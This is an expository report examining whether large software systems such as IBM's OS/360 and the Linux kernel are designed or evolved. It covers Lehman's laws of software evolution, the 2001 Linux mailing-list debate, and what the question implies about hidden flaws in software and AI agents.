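# Are large software systems designed or evolved, and what does the answer mean for their safety?

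## What it means for software to be designed or to evolve

Computer programs range from scripts of a few lines to systems of many millions, which thousands of people write and rewrite over decades. Engineers usually describe the making of such systems in the language of building: architects draw up a plan and programmers carry it out. A rival description comes from biology. On this view nobody plans the largest programs as wholes. They grow by small changes, the useful changes last, and the people who maintain the result do not fully understand it. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, denies that anyone designed it. The old dispute has gained weight now that AI systems write a good deal of new software and some of them modify themselves, because it supplies an argument about what to expect from AI:

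1. The largest programs exceed what one person can plan or understand.
2. They therefore develop through many small changes and selection among those changes.
3. This process leaves flaws that nobody foresaw and nobody can easily find.
4. AI agents that people produce in the same way will have such flaws too, with more at stake.

A language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue any text it receives, including program code. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product at OpenAI for which agents wrote every line, including the tests and documentation, while people directed them.

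Each premise can fail separately. A program too long for one person to read may still follow a plan divided among a team, as an airliner's design is, in which case the inference in premise 2 fails. Planned software also has flaws, so premise 3 matters only if piecemeal growth leaves more of them or makes them harder to find. Premise 4 is an analogy, and its strength depends on how closely making agents resembles making ordinary programs.

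### How much one person can read

The kernel of an operating system is the part that runs with full power over the hardware, and every other program on the machine depends on it. At the end of June 2026 the Linux blogger sk, in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, ran four counting tools over the newest development version of the Linux kernel. That version had 43.2 million lines in all files, about 32.4 million of them code and most of the rest comments and blank lines. Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, has 36.1 million lines of code, according to Open Hub's *Managed Projects*. Google as a whole had roughly two billion lines in January 2015, according to *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*. A later Google paper, *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (2025), gives the total only as "billions".

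Suppose an engineer reads 500 lines of code an hour, which is fast for anyone trying to follow what the code does, for eight hours a day, 220 days a year. That makes 880,000 lines a year, or 35.2 million over a 40-year career.

| Codebase | Lines of code | Years of reading | Working lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.2 | 32.4 million | 37 | 0.9 |
| Chromium | 36.1 million | 41 | 1.0 |
| Google (2015) | 2 billion | 2,273 | 57 |

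One person could just about read all of Linux in a working lifetime if it stopped changing. But it grew by about 563,000 lines between version 7.1 and the first test release of 7.2, and Leemhuis, in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*, gives an average growth of 400,000 lines per version. A new version appears every nine or ten weeks, and in that time the same person could read about 160,000 lines. At Google, programmers and automated tools changed around 15 million lines a week in 2014, which would take that person 17 years to read.

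These sums exaggerate the difficulty in one respect, because more than half of Linux consists of drivers, the code for particular devices. The driver for AMD's graphics chips alone takes up 6.35 million lines, many of them machine-generated definitions, and nobody needs to read those to understand how the kernel allocates memory. But the sums also understate the difficulty, since much of what matters is how the parts interact, which isn't written down in any file. When Meta (2026) used AI to map one of its large codebases, its engineers reported that agents usually fail on local conventions and on dependencies between modules that "aren't documented anywhere".

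Premise 1 therefore seems safe as a claim about detailed understanding, but less so as a claim about planning. In the lecture *Design Beyond Human Abilities*, Gabriel (2008), a computer scientist at IBM, argues that an "ultra large scale" system would be beyond a single team of any size, because its builders would work in different decades with different aims. But he meant systems that did not yet exist, with up to trillions of lines of code. He said that almost all the open-source software of his day was designed by a single person or a small group, and that volunteers extended only the fringes.

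### Planning and growing

Gabriel compares several definitions of design and finds that all of them include a purpose and a plan made before building begins. The most practical, which he takes from the programming-language designer Guy Steele, defines a design as enough information for a craftsman of typical skill to build the thing without too much creativity of his own. Gabriel's own, looser definition includes any thinking people do in anticipation of building, even while they type. Nearly all software is designed by that definition, which makes the question trivial. This report therefore uses design in the stricter sense of producing a system from a prior plan that sets out what each part should do and why. Evolution means change over generations through variation, inheritance and selection.

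Many engineers who reject the strict plan want to grow software instead, but growth need not be evolution. John Gall, a paediatrician who wrote *Systemantics* (1975), a half-humorous book on why systems fail, held that every complex system that works has developed from a simple one that worked, and that a complex system built from scratch never works. He offered no measurements to support this maxim. Frederick Brooks, who had managed IBM's OS/360 project, came to a similar view in his essay *No Silver Bullet*. He thought software too complicated for anyone to specify accurately in advance, and he advised engineers to study living things, whose secret was that they are "grown, not built". *Growing Software*, an essay that reprints the passage, observes that Brooks still meant deliberate engineering, in which programmers add a little, learn from it and add a little more. A farmer who breeds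 from his woolliest sheep, by contrast, nudges a process he barely understands, and may change other traits along with the wool.

Gabriel, following the researcher Adrian Thompson, sorts these approaches by how much the builder can predict. A builder who can work back from the goal to a complete blueprint should draw one up. Often the builder can predict only the effect of the next step, and should then build a little, look at the result and build again, which is how New York came about. If even small steps have unpredictable effects, the builder can only generate variants and keep the ones that do best. Gabriel thought the second approach, building piece by piece, was the most likely to produce very large systems in the near term.

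### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which software would have to meet to evolve in the biologist's sense. Individuals in a population vary, they differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and these differences are heritable, so the offspring of successful parents tend to succeed. While all three conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin pointed out that the argument requires no particular mechanism of inheritance, genetic or otherwise, and that cultural inheritance would work.

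Software has plenty of variation. On a typical workday in 2015, Google's developers made 16,000 changes to the company's code, and automated systems made another 24,000. Open Hub's *Chromium (Google Chrome)* records 175,068 changes by 2,687 contributors in the year to July 2026. Heredity is stronger in software than in any animal, because programmers rarely start from an empty file. A new version is a copy of the old one with some lines altered, and it inherits everything else, including the mistakes. Software also differs in how much it reproduces, because people copy some programs more than others. Developers build one library into thousands of products and ignore its rival, and users install one browser and delete another.

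The simplest model of such a contest appears in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Philosophy of Biology*. Let type A make up a share p of a population and type B the rest, and let each A leave on average W_A copies and each B leave W_B. After one generation the share of A is

p′ = pW_A / (pW_A + (1 − p)W_B).

Suppose a tenth of projects use library A and the rest use library B. If each project with A inspires two imitators and each project with B inspires one, A's share rises to 18% after one generation and 64% after four. The model assumes exact copying without mutation, which is a very good assumption for files, though a poor one for animals such as sheep.

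Biological evolution is a worse analogy for changes within a single codebase. Google keeps one main version of its code, and a good change that passes checks and review stays in that version rather than reproducing. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes processes in which successful variants spread by reproducing from those in which a central mechanism retains them, as the brain does when an animal learns by trial and error. The history of one program is closer to learning, while libraries that compete for users resemble the spread of a species.

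### Three meanings of "evolves"

Engineers most often use "evolution" to mean gradual change in one large program over many releases. Edward Lee, a computer scientist, notes this usage in *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?* and cites Meir Lehman, whose laws of software evolution came out of the study of OS/360. Gradual change does not require rivals or selection. Tax codes and cathedrals also evolve in this sense. Steady change in a program over 30 years is therefore no evidence about whether anyone planned the changes.

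A stronger sense is directed variation with selection, in which someone with a goal proposes a variant and something else determines whether it stays. At Google, for example, an engineer writes a change for a reason, and the program must pass a set of automatic checks, called a test suite, before the change goes in. One colleague reviews the change's quality, and an owner of that part of the code decides whether it belongs there. If it later causes widespread breakage, an automatic system removes it. Most of the proposed code now comes from AI, up from 25% in 2024, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

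Lee thinks that this still counts as Darwinian, and calls it facilitated evolution. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who remarked that the fishermen of Brittany copy every boat from another boat, and bad boats sink before anyone can copy them, so the sea shapes the design. Lee adds that predators also facilitate evolution, by killing. But both examples concern selection, whereas the doubt about software concerns variation, because each variant has a purposeful author. Godfrey-Smith answers that doubt better by pointing out that neither Darwin's summary of natural selection nor Lewontin's requires variation to be random, and that selection can work on variants that already tend to be useful.

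Finally, there is blind Darwinian evolution, in which variants arise without regard to their use. Gabriel recounts an experiment in which Thompson's group used it to produce a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. They used a 10-by-10 corner of a chip whose wiring a computer can reset. A string of 1,800 bits fully describes that corner, and a program kept a population of 50 such strings. It made each child by cutting two parents at a random point and joining the pieces, then changed an average of 2.7 bits per child. It loaded the candidates onto a real chip, measured the output and kept the best 50. After 5,000 generations it had a good but odd solution. The circuit had no clock, and its cells were far too few and too fast to time the signal the way an engineer would. It worked as an analogue device, although people regard the chip as digital.

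Even here the process was only partly blind, because the experimenters chose the test. Without them, what survives would depend only on the environment. Those who write about "evolvable AI", including Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in *Evolvable AI*, worry about this prospect.

### A matter of degree

Godfrey-Smith concludes that processes are more or less Darwinian, and that they can shift along several scales at once: how undirected the variation is, whether small improvements accumulate, and whether successful variants spread by reproducing. Software varies widely on these scales. Lee uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a lift controller, which does only what an engineer has provided for. Wikipedia and Facebook developed through decades of revision and many failures.

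The answer also depends on scale. A single change to Chromium may have an author, a purpose and a written justification, which makes it design in the strict sense, but nobody planned the combined result of the 175,068 changes made in a year. A process of selection can also produce foresight, as natural selection did by producing brains that plan. Forecasts about AI combine evolution and design too. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in its account of the work on evolvable AI, expects such systems to inherit acquired traits and to improve themselves by design rather than relying on lucky mutations.

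### Flaws that selection leaves in place

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a system do what its owner forbids. The argument for premise 3 is that selectors act only on what they can detect. If a change passes the tests and pleases the users, it stays, and any vulnerability hidden in it passes into every later copy. *Growing Software* cites the start-up Enrichlead, whose founder boasted that AI had written all of its code. The site visibly worked, but within days of the launch it turned out that anybody could reach the paid features or alter data. The founder could not repair the code to an acceptable standard and closed the project. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, apply the same reasoning to AI that people breed under full control. The breeders can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, which limits their chances of catching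 a rare, catastrophic failure.

Many flaws, however, do no harm. Gabriel cites the computer scientist Martin Rinard, who divides code into forgiving and unforgiving. In forgiving code, an error has little effect. If a video game divides by zero and carries on with the answer 7, for example, one pixel may be the wrong green for one frame. Rinard suspects that most code is forgiving, and that trying to fix it can do more damage than the bug. This is some reassurance about accidents, but much less about attackers, who look for the unforgiving code.

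Five questions, put to any particular system, show how far the premises hold for it:

1. Who, if anyone, understood the whole?
2. Where did new variants come from: people with a purpose, a language model, or chance?
3. What selected among them: tests, reviewers, users, a market, or bare survival?
4. What did each version inherit from the one before?
5. What went wrong, and would a plan have prevented it?

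## IBM's OS/360 and the laws of software evolution

IBM built OS/360 for System/360, the family of mainframe computers it announced in 1964. Brooks's team specified the system and designed its architecture before the first release went to customers. IBM then issued more than twenty releases in about twelve years, a sequence nobody had foreseen during the design. Two IBM researchers, Laszlo Belady and Meir Lehman, studied those releases, and their work founded the field of software evolution.

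### A program seen from outside

According to *On the evolution of Lehman's Laws* (Godfrey and German, 2013), IBM hired Lehman in 1964 to help build computers and in 1968 abruptly asked him to investigate how its programmers worked. He found that they judged their productivity by the lines of code they wrote in a day and the tests their code passed. Productivity was rising by those measures, but Lehman thought it had probably fallen over the lifetime of the whole product, because the developers were losing sight of the product.

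The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was then teaching design in the strictest sense, in which a programmer begins with an exact specification and refines it into a working program one provably correct step at a time. Lehman respected the idea but thought it impractical for the kind of work he had seen at IBM.

Belady and Lehman (1976), in *A model of large program development*, proposed to study programming as a physicist studies nature, by measuring the totals and looking for regularities before trying to explain them. IBM's records gave the date and size of each release and the number of modules that programmers had added, deleted or changed. A module was a piece of the system that had its own function and was stored as a unit. Belady and Lehman left out the first release, because it came from the original design work and no independent user had yet reported faults in it. They also left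 out a release that lay off the main line of development, which left 21 observations.

The data therefore begin after the design was finished. They record what happened to a planned system in use, so they cannot show how an unplanned one would have fared.

Complexity was harder to measure. A change stays local in a well-structured system but forces changes elsewhere in a tangled one. The authors therefore measured complexity as the share of all modules that programmers handled during a release. They called this definition "clearly inadequate" but used it because they had data for it.

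### Growth with a ripple

From release to release the figures jumped about. Averaged, they became strikingly smooth, and the size of the system fitted a straight line:

M = 760 + 200R + S + Z.

Here M is the number of modules in release R, S is a cyclical term and Z is a random one. Each release added 200 modules on average, and the linear trend gives 4,760 modules at release 20. The cyclical term represents a visible pattern in which periods of fast growth alternated with releases that added few modules.

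Net growth exceeded about 400 modules in only three releases. The first of these was so poor that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two brought long delays and disappointing performance, and after one of them, release 20, the operating system split into at least two independent systems, which was also unplanned. The limit of about 400 hardly changed in almost a decade, even though IBM's programmers gained experience, better tools and high-level languages.

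Programmers also worked at a steady pace, handling about eleven modules a day throughout the system's life, whatever managers did about methods and staffing. *The Characteristics of Large Systems*, another paper by Belady and Lehman, reported constant rates for other systems: about six modules a day for DOS, a smaller IBM operating system, and about eight for a military stock-control system. Some of this steadiness comes from their use of running totals, which can only rise and which hide a good deal of variation between releases.

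The finding on complexity deserves more suspicion. The share of modules handled, C, fitted the curve

C = 0.14 + 0.0012R²,

which gives 17% at release 5 and 62% at release 20. Belady and Lehman took this as evidence that the structure was decaying. But the gaps between releases were also growing. At eleven modules a day, 17% of the system at release 5 is about 27 days' work, and 62% of the much larger system at release 20 is about 268 days' work. (The releases overlapped, so these figures are rough.) Programmers who work at a steady pace for longer will touch more modules, however tidy the structure. Perhaps the releases took longer because each change had become more tangled, as the authors believed, but the numbers alone can't settle which caused which.

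### The feedback loop

To explain the ripple, Belady and Lehman treated the program, its programmers, its managers and its users as one system with feedback. The cycle runs roughly as follows:

1. Users want more functions and new hardware needs support, so managers schedule more growth.
2. The system gets bigger and the work more hurried. Design, coding and testing suffer, and the documentation falls behind.
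3. Testers miss many of the resulting faults, because they can check only the behaviour they have thought of. Customers use the released system in other ways and run into them.
4. Repairs take labour away from new functions. Programmers in a hurry tend to remove the symptom and leave the cause, and some repairs introduce faults of their own.
5. Progress becomes so slow that managers order a release devoted mostly to correction and rewriting. The system barely grows, or shrinks.
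6. The work becomes easier again, and the pressure for growth returns.

The ceiling fits this account. When programmers change too much before users try the result, faults build up and become entangled, which makes them far harder to sort out than the same number found a few at a time.

Belady and Lehman put the managers' dilemma into a small model. A fixed budget B pays for three things:

B = P + A + C.

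P is "progressive" work, such as adding new functions. A is "anti-regressive" work, such as documentation and restructuring, which keeps the system manageable but brings no immediate benefit. C is now the extra work caused by complexity. If each unit of progressive work requires k units of anti-regressive work to keep complexity from growing, and managers fund a fraction m of that requirement, then A = mkP.

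Suppose the budget is 100 and k is 0.25. Managers who do all the upkeep (m = 1) spend 20 on it and get 80 units of progress. Managers who do none get 100 units at first, which looks like a 25% gain in productivity. But the neglected work accumulates as C, which comes out of the same budget, and eventually progress drops below 80. Belady and Lehman simulated managers who neglect upkeep until progress falls, then do more of it, then cut back again. The simulation produced a ripple like the one in the data. The mechanism is therefore a plausible explanation, but Belady and Lehman had no separate measurements of k or m at IBM to check it against.

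Another model, of faults, bears directly on the claim that piecemeal change leaves flaws nobody can easily find. In it, each round of repair removes some faults, leaves others and creates a few new ones. After several rounds the system contains faults from the original design, faults that programmers made while repairing those, and faults from repairing the repairs. The number of possible fault histories doubles with every round, reaching 512 at the tenth, even if the total number of faults stays the same. Repairing such a system safely requires knowing its past as well as its present state.

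At IBM's scale nobody had that knowledge. Belady and Lehman defined a large program as one that a single person cannot grasp, however many lines it has. They thought a program might reach that point as soon as it needed two people, and that the problem became much worse at about eight, when the group needed a second level of management. Errors were then unavoidable, and users would find some of them. Organisations added to the problem by giving repairs to new recruits, who knew least about the system.

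### Evolution under management

"Evolution" in this work means managed change guided by feedback, not natural selection. The variation in OS/360 was directed, because programmers wrote each change for a reason. Selection came mostly from managers, who chose what went into each release, and from tests and customer complaints. Each release inherited nearly all its code from the one before.

OS/360 lacked a population in which some variants out-reproduced others. Belady and Lehman noticed this difference from biological evolution themselves. They observed that cars and aeroplanes, like organisms, evolve through newly built generations, whereas programmers alter a program in place. OS/360 did have variants of a sort, because customers often refused a repair for a fault that did not affect them, so several versions of the same module stayed in use at different sites. These versions did not compete,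 but they added to the work of the maintainers, who had to provide repairs that fitted all of them.

OS/360 still supports part of the claim that large programs develop without an overall plan. Managers planned every release, but none planned the growth curve, and when Belady and Lehman projected it forward, it differed significantly from IBM's own project plans. Many purposeful decisions produced this pattern with no need for blind variation, and much of it looks like what any organisation would produce if it kept postponing maintenance.

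### From three laws to eight

Belady and Lehman summed up their findings in three laws. A system in use keeps changing until it becomes cheaper to freeze it and build a replacement. The system's disorder, which they called entropy, increases unless someone works to reduce it. Its growth is erratic in the short run but regulates itself and follows steady long-term trends.

The laws then went through a good deal of evolution themselves. Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*, trace them from a lecture in 1974 through revisions in 1978 and 1980 to a final set of eight in 1996. These are the eight, in plain words:

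1. **Continuing change:** people must keep adapting a program that is in use, or it will satisfy its users less and less.
2. **Increasing complexity:** a changing program becomes more complex unless someone works to prevent it.
3. **Self-regulation:** measures of the program and of the work on it vary around regular trends.
4. **Conservation of organisational stability:** the average rate of effective work stays the same over the program's life.
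5. **Conservation of familiarity:** successive releases contain about the same amount of change, because people need time to learn what is new.
6. **Continuing growth:** a program needs more and more functions to keep its users satisfied.
7. **Declining quality:** a program seems to get worse unless its maintainers keep adapting it to its surroundings.
8. **Feedback system:** development consists of many interlocking feedback loops, and anyone who wants to improve it must treat it that way.

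The fifth law changed the most. In 1978 it stated the lesson of the 400 modules, that every system has a safe amount of growth per release and exceeding it causes trouble. By 1980 Lehman had changed the law to say that the content of releases stays constant. The OS/360 data supported an upper limit much better than a constant.

### Which programs have to change

Lehman first applied the laws to "large" programs, but he could not say how large a program had to be. In 1980 he instead classified programs by how they relate to the world.

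An S-type program is correct if it meets its exact specification. *Lehman's laws of software evolution* gives the example of a program that solves the eight queens puzzle, which requires placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The puzzle doesn't change, so a correct solution never needs to change either. A P-type program deals with a problem that people can state exactly but solve only approximately, such as chess. The rules of chess are fixed, but no computer can search every possible game, so programmers keep improving the approximation as they understand the problem better.

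An E-type program carries out a human activity and is embedded in the real world, so its use can change the problem it was written to solve. For example, when air-traffic control software lets controllers handle more aircraft, airlines schedule more flights, and the software then faces traffic its programmers did not have in mind. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), summarizing Lehman's 1980 paper, explains that such a program contains, at least in concept, a model of its own effects. Lehman expected P-type programs to keep changing too, but he thought E-type programs were the most prone to change because they help cause the changes they must then follow. The final eight laws apply only to E-type programs.

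Lehman held that engineers can always divide an E-type program further until every module is S-type, with its own specification that it can be proved to meet. Decades later, the developers of seL4 wrote a fixed specification for a whole operating-system kernel and proved that the code met it. However, a program can meet its specification and still be useless to the people who run it.

Lehman developed this thought into his principle of uncertainty, which Herraiz and colleagues quote: "No E-type program can ever be relied upon to be correct." He explained in 1996 that the real world has unlimited detail while a program is finite, so programmers fill the gap with assumptions about users, equipment and circumstances, some of which they make without noticing. The assumptions may all be true on the day of release, but more of them become false as the world changes, partly because of the program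 itself. No one can tell in advance what the program will do when an assumption it depends on is false. For example, programmers who stored the year as two digits assumed that their code would be out of use by 2000, so code that was still in use could become wrong without anyone changing it.

This weakens any simple link between evolution and unforeseen flaws. An E-type program would face the same danger even if engineers had planned every detail, and leaving it unchanged would not keep it safe. However, the principle does not cover how quickly assumptions become false or how much harm results, so it cannot be used to compare the risks of different programs.

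### Twenty data points

Critics objected to the word "law" as soon as Lehman used it. They argued that the regularities came from people's behaviour, which education could change, and perhaps only from the behaviour of people at IBM, working on one system with the technology of the 1970s. Lehman replied in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (1996) that the laws reflect the combined behaviour of many people in organisations, which software engineers do not control and have to accept. He added that data he had examined from several other systems agreed with the laws or at least did not contradict them. But he admitted that "a strong intuition" had played a part in his choice of the word "law".

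Others complained that the evidence was not statistically significant. Lehman thought they had misunderstood him, since he had never claimed to derive the laws from statistical models. He could not have, because even in the best case "there were only some twenty data points". He regarded the laws as an emerging theory, based partly on hints from the curves and much of the rest on experience of real projects. He wrote that statistical support might come one day but had not come yet, which leaves the laws as hypotheses.

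A harsher blog post, *Lehman 'laws' of software evolution* (2019), puts the number of data points at 19 and objects that the laws are too vague to refute and useless for prediction. The complaint about prediction is fair to the eight general laws, which contain no numbers, but not to the original model of OS/360, which gave definite numbers that IBM's planners used. Vagueness has even confused the record of test results. A researcher named Lawrence tested the first five laws against other systems in 1982. Herraiz and colleagues report that he confirmed the first two, but a later team that set out to repeat his tests reports that he confirmed only the first.

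Even so, people still use the laws. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites them in a study of how the software around AI coding agents changes, and *The Divine Software Engineering Comedy* (2025) objects that nobody has added a ninth law.

### Nine open-source programs

The later team, Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, tested all eight laws on nine open-source C programs in *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (2011). The programs included the database engine SQLite, the secure login tool OpenSSH and the file server Samba, whose main program grew from 5,514 lines to over a million. The data covered 705 releases over a combined 108 years, compared with 21 releases for OS/360. Since the laws don't specify measurements, the team had to choose its own, and it tried several for most laws.

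| Law | What the team looked for | Programs that fit, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing change | Changes in the code | 9 |
| Increasing complexity | A rise in five measures of complexity | 1 to 9, depending on the measure |
| Self-regulation | Some releases that shrink | 8 |
| Organisational stability | A constant rate of work, or falling rates of change and growth | 0 |
| Familiarity | Constant growth per release, or a decline in growth or change | 0 |
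| Continuing growth | More lines, modules and definitions | 9 |
| Declining quality | More defects, in total or relative to code | 0 |
| Feedback system | Growth that slows along a particular curve | 1 to 9, depending on the measure |

Only the laws of continuing change and continuing growth held for every program on every measure. They were also the easiest to confirm, because the team had selected programs with long histories and active maintainers, which naturally change. Testing the more interesting part of the first law, that a program which stops changing will disappoint its users, would require following abandoned programs.

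The failures also need interpreting. A constant rate of work should not be expected from an open-source project that keeps gaining volunteers. Total complexity rose in all nine programs, as it would in any growing program, but in eight of them the connections between modules through shared data fell as a share of all possible connections. Lehman's law allows for this if programmers work to reduce complexity. In an earlier study, however, the team had found that programmers rarely do so on purpose, and that complexity usually falls as a by-product of a larger reorganisation.

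One result not visible in the table counts in Lehman's favour. Neamtiu and colleagues observed that smaller releases tend to follow those with many changes, and that major releases introduce many defects, some of which the subsequent minor releases remove. Belady and Lehman saw much the same cycle at IBM. The feedback loop may well be real even if the laws Lehman drew from it are not general.

How widely the laws apply seems to depend on who pays for the work. Herraiz and colleagues describe Pirzada's 1988 doctoral thesis, which compared several lines of the Unix operating system. The commercial line followed the laws and its growth slowed, whereas the lines from research laboratories and universities kept growing fast, and one of them accelerated. Later studies found accelerating growth in Linux too, at least for some years. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes*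 (2025), which also studied open-source projects, mostly contradicts the law of smooth growth and notes that Lehman worked mainly on privately managed software. A company with a fixed staff and a release date has to choose between new functions and upkeep in a way that a growing group of volunteers does not.

The law of declining quality matters most for safety, and the open-source results on it are encouraging. Defects per line of code fell in all nine programs as they grew. If piecemeal change added faults faster than people could remove them, the figure should have risen. But the team counted defects from bug reports and release notes, which depend on how many people use a program and what they notice. A vulnerability that does not affect ordinary users can remain undiscovered, and therefore uncounted, for years.

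## Linux: a kernel its creator says was never designed

Unlike OS/360, which IBM's engineers planned before anyone used it, Linux gained its users and most of its programmers during development. Linus Torvalds announced it on the internet in August 1991, and the first production version, released in March 1994, had about 165,000 lines of code. In 2001 he called it the most widely deployed Unix. On 30 November that year, several developers argued on the kernel's mailing list about whether anyone had designed it.

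### The argument on the mailing list

Larry McVoy, a developer who admired the strict engineering at Sun Microsystems, complained that Linux had no particular direction. Another developer, Rik van Riel, agreed and wrote that it seemed to progress through sheer luck. Torvalds (2001), in *Coding style*, replied that this was a strength. He wrote that human beings are more complicated than any machine, and that they came about through luck and three other things that Linux also had. Its programmers shared source code freely, as organisms share DNA. Its users replaced bad versions with better ones. A great many people also tried things in parallel, without direction.

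Tim Hockin objected that programmers don't have tens of thousands of years and must use their intellect to root out bad ideas. Torvalds answered that livestock breeders had made big differences in a few decades, although they controlled only which animals bred. Programmers also influence the mutations, which saves more time. But he thought that too much direction did harm, as when breeders push a dog breed too far. He believed Sun was inbreeding its version of Unix for a narrow market.

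Victor Yodaiken, of the software company FSMLabs, disagreed: "Linux is what it is because of design, not accident." Torvalds conceded that there was some design. Unix had provided a scaffold for Linux and given its developers a common mental picture, which made changes easier to discuss. But he compared this to knowing that a car will have four wheels and headlights, and said the hard part is the details. He said the system he had imagined ten years earlier had nothing in common with the Linux of 2001, which had grown through mutations that were "less than random".

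Yodaiken replied that Dennis Ritchie and Ken Thompson, the creators of Unix, had given it an overall architecture. Torvalds offered to bet five dollars that they would disagree with Yodaiken. He wrote that anyone who wanted to see more thorough design should look at L4 and Plan 9, and remarked that neither was very popular or well known. L4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does the bare minimum and leaves other services to separate, isolated programs. Plan 9 is an operating system associated with the programmer Rob Pike.

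McVoy didn't object to letting software evolve, but he insisted that somebody had to oversee it. He told Torvalds that if this was false, Torvalds wasn't needed and should step down. Torvalds cheerfully agreed that he was dispensable. He said he directed some of the work, but so did other leading developers and many companies, and the users did the "fitness testing".

Torvalds argued mainly that a tightly controlled team reaches its goal with less effort but cannot know in advance that the goal is the right one. Linux developers each improve something for their own reasons, so the project has direction on a small scale and hardly any on a large one. In his view, if everyone follows a single path, one mistake is enough to ruin the whole project. Developers who try many directions may miss the goal they had in mind, but they have to satisfy so many different opinions that they avoid the worst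 mistakes.

McVoy conceded part of the argument the next day. He wrote that Sun's architects had built a networking system called STREAMS because they thought it would be better than sockets, the existing method, and then refused to admit their mistake, whereas Linux weeded out such things quickly. But by his own account, Ritchie had written a mechanism called "streams" to make terminal handling more flexible, and other people adopted it for networking because their version of Unix had none. That makes STREAMS an odd example of failed design, since evolution often puts old parts to new uses.

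### Does "unplanned" mean "undesigned"?

Torvalds told Yodaiken that design means knowing what you are going to write. That is close to the strict sense of the word, and in that sense he was right that the kernel as a whole was not designed, since by his own account he had not foreseen it. Yodaiken used the word more loosely, to describe a programmer reading the literature, thinking hard, trying something and implementing it. He added that nobody believed in the textbook sequence of specification, design and implementation, so its absence did not prove that Linux lacked design. This seems a fair reply, since programmers may well have planned individual parts of the kernel even though nobody planned the whole.

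The scaffold also matters more than the comparison with the car suggests. A programmer writing a Unix-like kernel starts with files, processes and a set of requests that programs may make, and other people have already settled what most of these should do. He can also test the kernel with existing programs. Thousands of strangers can then work on separate parts because they agree on how the parts should behave from outside. That agreement is a plan, even though it doesn't specify how each part should work inside.

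L4 and Plan 9 are only two systems, so their unpopularity is weak evidence that design makes systems unpopular. Popularity depends on price, timing and available hardware as well as on how people built the software, and it is a poor measure of reliability. A fair comparison would also have to count the unplanned kernels that nobody remembers. Torvalds applied this reasoning selectively. In 2003 he wrote that inventors take credit for deep thought because the winners write the history and everyone forgets the losers, but the same is true of projects that grew without a plan.

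Torvalds argued in the same discussion that selection creates the design and that intelligence only reduces the effort that trials take. He thought a complete redesign almost always ends in disaster, because it fixes the known problems but breaks things that nobody thought about because they worked so well. This is a better argument than the one from popularity because it explains why large unplanned steps should fail even when clever people take them. The old code contains solutions to problems that no living programmer remembers.

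According to the news site LXer, the developer Greg Kroah-Hartman later quoted Torvalds's own line back to him, that Linux is evolution and not intelligent design. Torvalds replied that evolution often does odd things because it makes small changes that "DO NOT BREAK at any point", and that an intermediate form that cannot live is a dead end. He thought the kernel resembled bacteria more than mammals in this respect.

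Kernel developers have a practical reason to want the kernel to work after every change. If one release runs properly and the next crashes, a developer can test a version halfway between them, then keep halving the remaining changes until only the faulty one is left. Fourteen tests are enough to find the faulty change among 14,000, provided that the intermediate versions run.

The requirement that each step must work rules out sudden leaps, but programmers can still plan ahead. Unlike natural selection, they can make a long series of changes, each harmless and useless by itself, because they know where the series leads. For version 6.19 Kuninori Morimoto contributed 459 changes, many of them part of a large reorganisation of the sound code. For version 7.0 Kees Cook introduced a new way of requesting memory and changed thousands of places that used the old one.

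### How a change gets in

A developer who wants to change Linux sends a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove, to the people responsible for that part of the kernel. They criticise it, and the developer usually revises it. If the maintainer accepts the patch, he signs it and adds it to his own copy of the kernel. A separate copy combines the maintainers' work so that they can find clashes early. At the start of each release cycle, Torvalds spends two weeks merging what they send him. A series of test releases, called release candidates, then adds mostly fixes until he issues the final version.

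Most Linux patches don't compete with other patches. If someone submits a driver for a new graphics chip, the alternative is having no driver. The maintainer can accept the driver, reject it or ask for improvements, and natural selection has no equivalent of that last option. As at Google, the process is more like learning than like the spread of a species.

Occasionally two variants do compete. The developers of version 7.2 meant to introduce a fairer way of sharing the graphics processor's time, but OMG! Ubuntu (2026) reports that they returned to the old first-in-first-out method at the last minute after complaints about performance. Version 7.3 lets administrators run rival schedulers side by side, so that different groups of programs on one machine use different rules for sharing the main processor. Whole operating systems also compete. Torvalds was describing that kind of competition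 when he wrote that Sun was doomed, but most of his examples of mutation came from inside a single system. Linux's success against other systems can show that it suited its users as a whole, but not that selection among patches was the reason.

Users are weaker selectors than Torvalds implied. *Perpetual Development* (Feitelson, 2011) describes the kernel as a continually growing backbone from which production versions branch off. Users run the branches while developers keep extending the backbone, using the feedback they receive. Some branches last for years. Version 2.4, released in January 2001, still had maintainers in late 2010. But new versions descend from the backbone, not from the branches that have the most users or last the longest. Users influence the next version mainly by reporting what broke, and developers decide what to do about it.

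The maintainers therefore make the final decision. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, found that 56% of the patches in that version had a tag naming a reviewer and 10% had one naming a tester. These tags don't record all the checking, since a maintainer who accepts a patch has usually looked at it too, but they suggest that a large minority of changes had little formal review beyond that. One reviewer, Charles Keepax, reviewed 310 patches in 70 days, mostly in the sound drivers.

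Torvalds also enforces a rule that a change to the kernel must not break programs that already run on it. Each version must therefore inherit the behaviour those programs depend on, and even a mistake becomes permanent once enough programs rely on it. Developers can rearrange nearly anything inside the kernel, and they remove features that hardly anyone uses. Version 7.2, for example, dropped a 40-year-old graphics driver and more than 13,000 lines of code for emulating parts of an old processor. The rule preserves behaviour that people would miss, but it does nothing about hidden vulnerabilities, and Linux has had critical ones.

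### Growth without a brake

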